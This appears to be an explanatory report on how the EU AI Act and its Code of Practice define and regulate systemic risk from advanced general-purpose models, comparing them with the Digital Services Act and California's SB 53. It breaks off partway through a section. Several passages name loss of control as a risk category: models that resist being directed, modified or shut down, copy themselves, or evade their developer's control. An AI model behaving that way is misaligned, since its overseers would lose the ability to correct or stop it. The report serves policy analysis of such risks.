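# Catastrophic and Loss-of-Control Risks in the EU's Rules for General-Purpose AI

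## What does EU law require of providers of the most advanced AI models?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are roughly risks of large-scale harm arising from those models' capabilities. The Act's binding articles do not list these risks, though its preamble gives examples. Thirteen independent experts drew up a fixed list in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four categories of risk for these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber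 offence; and harmful manipulation. Some of these harms have never occurred on the scale the experts had in mind, which makes them hard to write into law.

### The AI Act, and the difference between a model and a system

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and providers of these systems must meet detailed requirements. The third level carries mainly transparency duties. The fourth, which includes most AI in use, carries almost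 no duties.

A system in this sense is a finished product. A model is the trained component inside it, which becomes part of a system once someone adds a user interface and anything else the product needs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Other companies can build the same model into thousands of systems, for uses such as customer service, programming or medical records, and the model's developer cannot foresee them all. Rules that depend on how a product is used therefore fit such a model badly. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The legislators added one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

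The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Some models that meet these criteria don't qualify, and some that miss them do. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count.

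The Act divides general-purpose models into two classes. Providers of any general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have these duties and four more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* clarifies who the duties apply to. A provider may be based anywhere in the world, as long as it places the model on the EU market. Offering access over the internet counts as placing it on the market, and so does using the model internally in a process that is essential to a service for others. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider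 itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation.

### How a model enters the stricter class

*Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 published by the European Commission, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex that include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of business users.

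Capabilities are difficult to compare, so the first route comes with a shortcut. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Engineers usually estimate that figure for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The factor of six has a plain origin. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

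6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the threshold. Training would pass the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the threshold.

The formula covers only the main training run, but under Recital 111 the legal total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model whose main training run falls just under the threshold may therefore end up over it. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula uses only the active ones, so a very large model can need less computation than its size suggests.

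The European Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when it set the lower threshold of 10²³, and the same weakness applies to the 10²⁵ threshold. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may match older models trained with more. The Commission has both the power and the duty to change the 10²⁵ threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It had not changed in the text of July 2026.

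*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. A company planning a training run like the one above knows the result of the multiplication before training starts, so the deadline can fall long before release. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The duties still apply from the time the model reaches the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider, according to the European Commission. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on the second route can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

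### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets four legal duties for providers in the stricter class. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Finally, they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity, because safeguards that depend on the provider do not apply to a stolen copy.

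The second duty is the broadest and causes most of the difficulty. It covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so a provider's responsibility begins before release. Yet Article 55 does not list the risks to look for or limit how much risk a provider may accept. Recital 110 gives examples, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and issues of control, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and imposes no duty of its own. A company could read all of Article 55 and still not know whether it had to test its model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, for example.

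### What the legislators left to codes of practice

The AI Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks, but the Act largely left it to the drafters of the first code of practice to decide which risks providers had to look for. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover the duties of both classes of provider. For the class with stricter duties, a code should identify the "type and nature" of the systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, and set out how providers are to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. *Recital 116* likewise calls for a taxonomy of these risks. Codes should also have clear objectives, and participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done.

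The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. They were unpaid, and most came from universities and research bodies outside the EU. They wrote the text over several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Unlike a European technical standard, the text did not need the participants' consensus.

The Code of Practice has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, is for the few providers with a model in the stricter class, and it contains the four risk categories. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which summarises each measure, a signatory writes a standing Framework for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and then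 a Model Report on each model before release. Article 55 requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay". The Code is more specific, and the overview lists a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

### What signing the Code does in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply to providers whether or not they sign. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, whereas some commentators write that signing gives a company a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that phrase means specifically that a company is taken to comply until an authority proves otherwise.

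Article 55(2) contradicts the commentators. It gives the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that the Commission requests from the official standards bodies. The same paragraph gives codes of practice a weaker role. Providers may rely on them "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, and none was available when the Code came into use. The commentators probably read the sentences on standards and codes as one.

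EU legislators confirmed in Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, which is about authorised representatives; the drafters evidently meant Article 55(2).) The regulation also removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Lawyers had disagreed about what general validity would mean for companies that had not signed the code. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission and the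 Board had already found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025.

Signing brings a considerable practical advantage but only a modest legal one. A signatory that keeps its commitments has an accepted way to show compliance, though the Commission may still find on the facts that it broke the law. A provider that has not signed has the same duties, but it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and persuade the Commission that they are adequate, which will probably mean more questions and paperwork.

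### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that the first list of signatories had about 26 companies. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small or specialist firms that probably train nothing near 10²⁵ operations, so the Safety and Security Chapter has no practical consequence for them.

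Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

### The timetable

- **2 August 2025:** the duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose models.
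- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gains its powers to enforce them, including by fines.
- **2 August 2027:** providers must have brought models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.
- **2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, first for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, then for AI in regulated products.

The last entry comes from the Omnibus, which postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The legislators changed the dates for high-risk systems in Article 113 but kept point (b), under which the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. News of an "AI Act delay" nevertheless gave some readers the impression that every date had moved. The chapter on general-purpose models depended less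 on the unfinished standards and national authorities, since the Commission enforces it directly and the Code was already in use.

For the first year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Office intended to continue these talks after 2 August 2026 and to use its new powers where talks were not enough.

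## What makes a risk "systemic" under the AI Act?

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' "reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

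Each of these phrases has at least two plausible meanings. Depending on which meanings apply, providers must look only for new dangers that the most capable models create, or also for everyday harms from models that millions of people use. EU lawyers usually interpret a text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, the three methods listed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These methods don't all lead to the same reading here, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter authoritatively.

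### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The word "specific" is harder to interpret. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three possible meanings.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. This could mean that only the most advanced models pose that category of risk at all. Almost nothing would then meet the definition, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even weapons. It could mean that the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Or it could mean only that the risk comes from a capability the most advanced models have, even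 if every other model has it too. False or discriminatory text could then count, because writing fluent text is such a capability.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to take the last of these meanings, but conclude that the comparison of levels fits the Act best. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree. The Act also links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would make little sense if every text generator had them.

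An example with invented numbers illustrates the comparison of levels. Suppose older models create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the newest models a 1 in 1,000 chance. Expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 1 a year, so the risk is specific to the newest models. Now suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 50 people a year, regardless of which models people use. That toll is 50 times as high as the one expected from attacks. But the newest models add nothing to it, so the risk isn't systemic, however large it is.

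### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The Act gives no figure for "significant", and the grammar around it is loose. The "or" most naturally joins two causes of market impact. A risk may affect the market because very many people and businesses use the models, or because the models cause serious harm to health, safety or rights. Either way, the risk must affect the market and be specific to high-impact capabilities. The repeated "due to" puts both causes under the market-impact requirement, which makes it difficult to argue for a wider definition that covers serious harm without any market impact.

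The meaning of "Union market" is also uncertain. The Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market. "Union market" could therefore mean commerce, and the test would be whether a risk would disrupt trade or cost businesses money. A wave of AI-written falsehoods about an election might fail that test. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader meaning, in which the market is a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights as part of its structure. The definition of systemic risk partly supports them, because it names harm to fundamental rights as a possible cause of market impact. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, since a provider or regulator would still have to identify the impact on the market.

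The market test probably matters little for the gravest risks, because an epidemic or a long power cut would disrupt trade across the EU and so meet the test on any interpretation. It matters more for harms to dignity or public debate, where the economic effect is indirect.

The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" matter more for catastrophic risks, because they allow a harm to count before it has happened. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence makes an unprecedented harm foreseeable. The Code of Practice gives some guidance in its preamble, reproduced on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Signatories accept there that they should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and research when they identify risks, so a provider can't dismiss a danger merely because today's model is slightly too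 weak to cause it.

### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

The simplest example of this element is a flaw that products inherit from a model. If a widely used model ranks certain job applicants unfairly, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. Hacker and colleagues describe this spread, from a model down to the services that depend on it, as vertical.

Catastrophic risks often spread by routes other than the value chain. If one person used a chatbot to make a pathogen, the disease would spread by infection and need not involve any other company in the value chain. A model that escaped its developer's control before release might never have entered a value chain at all. Whether such cases fit the definition depends largely on whether "that can be propagated" refers to the risk, the negative effects or the impact. The Code's drafters chose the impact, according to the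 text published by the Future of Life Institute. That reading makes it easier to include the pathogen, whose effects would reach businesses and users everywhere, but it stretches the meaning of "value chain".

In finance, "systemic" refers to the collapse of a whole system rather than of its parts, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the AI Act uses the term much more broadly, for harms that arise from a model's interaction with society as well as for failures inside a connected system. A single catastrophic terrorist attack, for example, can be systemic under the Act even though it would not be in the financial sense.

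### Recital 110 and what a recital can do

The Act's preamble has a much longer and more concrete account of systemic risk. The list in the European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes and economic security. It also includes the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then turns to risks that "international approaches" have identified:

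- deliberate misuse, and unintended loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- lower barriers to making or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
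- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

This list mixes harms (a major accident), abilities that could lead to harm (self-replication) and ways in which harm spreads (a chain reaction). It also includes risks that have never materialised and others that were familiar long before ChatGPT. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend on such things as its autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

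The recitals in a law's preamble state the reasons for the law, as the EU treaties require. The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but can't itself be a rule. It held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify a departure from the law's articles. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble can't be used to interpret an article in a way that clearly contradicts the article's wording.

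A court can therefore use Recital 110 to choose between two possible meanings of "specific", but not to ignore the word. A provider also wouldn't break the law simply by leaving out a risk on the recital's list. A regulator would have to show that the omitted risk met the definition in Article 3(65), and could cite the recital as evidence that the legislators thought such risks might meet it.

### Frontier capabilities or reach?

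The central dispute is whether a risk can be systemic without frontier capabilities, the abilities that only the most advanced models have. The narrow reading requires these capabilities, while the broad reading also includes harms that any competent model could cause, once enough people use the model.

The best argument for the narrow reading is the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which applies to the whole definition. Recital 111 adds that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act's main tests for placing a model in the stricter class are high-impact capabilities and the compute threshold used as a proxy for them, and neither measures how many people use the model.

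Supporters of the broad reading can cite the same recital, under which a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". This "or" makes reach an alternative to capabilities, whereas the one in Article 3(65) only separates two causes of market impact. Annex XIII, which is binding, also makes reach a criterion when the Commission designates a model. It presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

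*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the practical case for counting a model's reach. The study, written by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that chatbots influence what their users read and believe. One slanted answer does little harm, but millions with the same slant could shift public opinion, reinforce stereotypes or spread a misconception about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have such a bias, so the danger depends on the number of users.

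Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone probably can't cause a catastrophe. But they argue that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely the dangers of frontier capabilities are. They also list the drawbacks of a wider scope. More providers would have to comply, attention might shift away from the most dangerous capabilities, and the AI Office would need staff who understand social effects as well as weapons and hacking. Rules about bias would also be politically contentious in some countries.

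The argument for the broad reading is stronger on which models should fall into the stricter class than on which risks a provider must then assess. The Commission could designate a popular but unexceptional model because of its reach. Article 55 would then oblige the provider to assess "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) still ties to high-impact capabilities. On the narrow reading, the provider might have little or nothing to assess. This odd result suggests that the legislators never fully reconciled reach with capabilities. The wording nevertheless favours the narrow reading on which risks count, because a recital can't override "specific to" in Article 3(65). The narrow reading also weakened the case for making discrimination a compulsory category in the Code.

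### What the Code's drafters assumed

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Safety and Security Chapter took the narrow view. In a statement published the same day as the Code, they said they had assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the duties on systemic risk. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

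The drafters worried about the compute threshold because, although a handful of models exceeded it when the Act passed, they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. Their chapter requires extensive testing and reporting, which a large laboratory can afford but a small company with a mid-range model may not be able to. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider thresholds based on capabilities, and give providers a quick way to contest the classification. They also wanted it to publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

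The request shows that the drafters did not think the Act's wording guaranteed the narrow reading. A year later, the Commission described the scope more broadly. Its statement on the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026, reported in the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, listed the Code's four categories and added "threats to fundamental rights". A press statement doesn't settle the meaning of a law, but providers would be unwise to assume that the AI Office will look only at those four categories.

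In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI told Soares (2026) that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office could do so and still consider a broad range of risks, including by asking those providers about fundamental rights.

### A benchmark that moves and a threshold that doesn't

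"Most advanced" means something different after each major release. Carey calls the definition recursive because it measures advanced models against whichever models are currently the most advanced. A company planning a model can't know for certain what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to quantify this comparison, again for the Joint Research Centre. They took the results of more than 30 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. To score a model, they write each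 result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply the four fractions by 2.60, 3.27, 2.30 and 1.98 respectively, add the products and subtract 5.25.

As an example they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the reference model, which put the cut-off at 0.99. Imagine a model that scores 70%, 50%, 50% and 90% on the four tests:

1.82 + 1.64 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.14

The imaginary model passes the cut-off and has high-impact capabilities. If the regulator then chose a stronger reference model, with 90%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the cut-off would rise to about 3.66, and the imaginary model would lose its status without having changed.

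Hobbhahn and colleagues intend this to happen. They recommend revising the tests and the cut-off every six months, and acknowledge that some models would drop out. Tests also stop distinguishing between the leading models over time, and the researchers thought it plausible that HumanEval had done so by May 2025. Their method measures general ability, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field.

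Hacker and colleagues object that a model's risks don't disappear when a competitor releases a better one. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, and if its developer published its parameters, anyone may still have a copy. One can reply that an old model adds little danger once stronger ones are available, because an attacker would use those instead. But if "specific" means a higher level of risk than in lesser models, this reasoning implies that the extra risk from the best models shrinks as cheap ones catch up in some dangerous skill. If they caught up completely, the risk would no longer be specific to the frontier, even though the skill would then be available to everyone.

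The compute threshold causes the opposite problem because, unless it is raised, it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Carey put the number of models above it at around 25 in 2025. Recital 111 calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold. Until the Commission adds them or raises the threshold, a model can be presumed to be covered even if it does not meet the legal definition.

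### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models made by the company EvolutionaryScale for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or a description of its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Researchers can use it to look for medicines and vaccines, but the same abilities might help someone design a biological weapon. Because of this risk, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined whether the Act's duties apply to ESM3 in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*.

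Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. Modest help with several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Raising four of the chances to 60% would double that to about 1.6%. These figures are only an illustration, and Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, partly because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

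The Act may not cover this danger even if it is real, because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display "significant generality". ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, but all within protein biology. Recital 98 suggests that ESM3 qualifies, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Recital 99 suggests that it doesn't, since the recital's examples of general models generate text, audio, images or video.

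The Commission's guidelines make it even less likely that the rules cover ESM3. The model does not meet the language criterion in their rule of thumb, which the Commission included because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. The guidelines' examples of models outside the scope also include one trained specifically to model physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 probably falls outside the rules.

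Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute to the smallest version, which anyone can download. That figure belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which users can reach only through the company's own service, with safety filters. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, for which the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through the data. It therefore meets neither the guidelines' compute criterion of 10²³ operations nor their language criterion, so the version that worries Qureshi and colleagues most is even harder to bring under the Act.

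The Commission could still classify ESM3 as general-purpose by interpreting "generality" more broadly, and then designate it as having systemic risk. Annex XIII gives this some support because it lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider. The Commission would also have to decide what "match or exceed" means for a specialized model. ESM3 may surpass the leading chatbots at designing proteins, but it can't do most of what they do. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest rewriting the guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls. Amending the Act would be the most secure solution, but it would take the longest.

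### Two other ways to write the law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, takes a different approach. It doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 lists four groups of risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

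The Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so coverage depends only on reach. A platform stays covered even if a competitor has better technology, and nobody has to prove an impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Its list of systemic risks shows companies where to start and clearly includes harms to rights. But the list doesn't show when a harm becomes systemic rather than isolated. Critics whom Hacker and colleagues review argue that this leaves the answer to political pressure and to bargaining between platforms and regulators.

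California chose numbers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

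- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

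The numbers make it much easier to agree on which outcomes count, but they don't help predict them. A developer must still judge whether a disaster that has never happened is "foreseeable and material". Precise limits also exclude some harms, narrowly in the case of an incident that injured 50 people. They would also exclude slow damage spread over thousands of small events, and a cyberattack in which people closely directed the model, however much it helped them.

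Three examples show how differently the laws work:

| Risk | AI Act | Digital Services Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps someone release a toxin that kills 60 people | Probably covered, if lesser models would give much less help | Covered only if the risk arises from a very large platform or search engine | Covered |
| A popular older model misinforms voters for months | Covered only on the broad reading | Covered if the model is part of a very large platform or search engine | Not covered |
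| A small protein-design model helps someone design a pathogen | Probably not covered, because the model may not be general-purpose | Not covered, unless a very large platform offers the model | Not covered, because the model used too little compute |

The Code combines the EU's two approaches. Like the Digital Services Act, it lists systemic risks, and it keeps the definition in Article 3(65) as the test for any risk outside its four categories. When in doubt, signatories must also interpret the list in light of that definition, so the uncertainty about "specific" and "reach" carries over into the Code.

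## How did the drafts arrive at four risk categories?

The list of compulsory risks went through four published versions in just under eight months. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six categories in their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks later, had five. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had four, and the same four are in the final chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

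The drafters merged one of the two missing categories, automated AI research, into loss of control. They moved the other, discrimination, to a longer list of risks that a provider has to assess only under certain conditions.

| Concern | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Compulsory: "Cyber offence" | Compulsory, same name | Compulsory, same name | Compulsory, same name |
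| Weapons of mass destruction | Compulsory: "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | Compulsory, same name | Compulsory, same name | Compulsory: "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" |
| Manipulation | Compulsory: "Persuasion and manipulation" | Compulsory: "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Compulsory: "Harmful manipulation" | Compulsory, same name |
| Control over models | Compulsory: "Loss of Control" | Compulsory: "Loss of human oversight" | Compulsory: "Loss of control" | Compulsory, same name |
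| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a category of its own | Example under loss of human oversight, and a source of risk | Part of loss of control, and a source of risk | Possible cause of loss of control, and a source of risk |
| Discrimination | Compulsory: "Large-scale discrimination" | Compulsory: "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | On the list of other risks | Among the examples of other risks |
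| Other risks | Providers may add them | Providers must consider a list | Providers must add those they can foresee, if specific to high-impact capabilities | Providers must draw on a list of examples when looking for them |

### Who took part, and what they wanted

About 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states and international observers, took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). A first consultation, which closed in September 2024 before the drafting began, drew 427 submissions. The first draft drew 354 and the second 336.

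Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second, and less than three weeks for the third. The drafters had meant to finish by 2 May 2025 but were about ten weeks late.

In their notes on the risk list, the drafters credit only "stakeholder feedback", so it's hard to trace specific changes to specific groups. Many of the requests they describe in the third draft would have made the duties clearer, narrower or cheaper. Some participants asked for a plainer account of how to identify risks. Others pointed out that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to forecast than capabilities, so the drafters now asked only for forecasts of capabilities. They also dropped the requirement to re-evaluate models every six months and the duty to monitor retired models, which seemed especially impractical for models that anyone can download.

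Large developers wanted fewer obligations. By February 2025, Meta was complaining that the draft went beyond the Act. *EU AI Act* (2024), comments from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, specifically addressed the systemic risks in the first draft, which shows that the list became contentious early. Civil society groups mostly wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the talks in March 2025 because it thought the draft did too little for access to reliable information.

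The member states' demands are harder to trace, because the drafts record only that their representatives met the chairs through the AI Board. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs from early on, whereas the European Commission announced additional workshops for civil society and downstream industry with the third draft. That order probably gave providers an advantage, though it doesn't prove that they decided the outcome.

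### Type, nature and source

The drafters built their taxonomy around the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, which Article 56 requires a code to identify. The type is the harm in question, such as a large cyberattack. The nature covers features of the harm, such as how fast it arrives and whether anyone can undo it. A source is anything that helps cause the harm. The drafters divided the sources into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting lets it do, for example through access to tools).

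For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a capability. It becomes more dangerous if criminals can remove the model's safeguards or run thousands of copies at once, which are both affordances. The type of risk is cyber offence. The nature of the risk includes its speed, because automated attacks can reach many targets before anyone repairs the flaw. But a security team could use the same skill to find and fix the flaw first.

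For this reason, the drafters explained in the second draft that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They dropped the word "dangerous" from the first draft's list of "dangerous model capabilities" and added that a model with such capabilities doesn't necessarily pose systemic risk. If a model scores high on a hacking test, the provider therefore still has to work out who could use the skill, what safeguards they would face and how much damage they could do. This is more accurate than treating every worrying skill as a risk, but it also makes it easier for a company to argue that a bad test result is harmless.

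The drafters changed the "nature" part more than the others. In the first draft, it listed eight ways to describe a risk, including whether the harm is intentional, whether people can see it while it is happening, and whether it has occurred before. These helped a provider describe a risk but not decide whether it was systemic. A month later, the drafters replaced them with a shorter set that could serve as criteria and dropped the distinction between precedented and unprecedented risks.

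### How a concern became a category

The first draft had six categories but no criteria for choosing them. The drafters asked participants what makes a risk systemic and which risks they should add first. In the second draft they set out the considerations they had used, in three groups:

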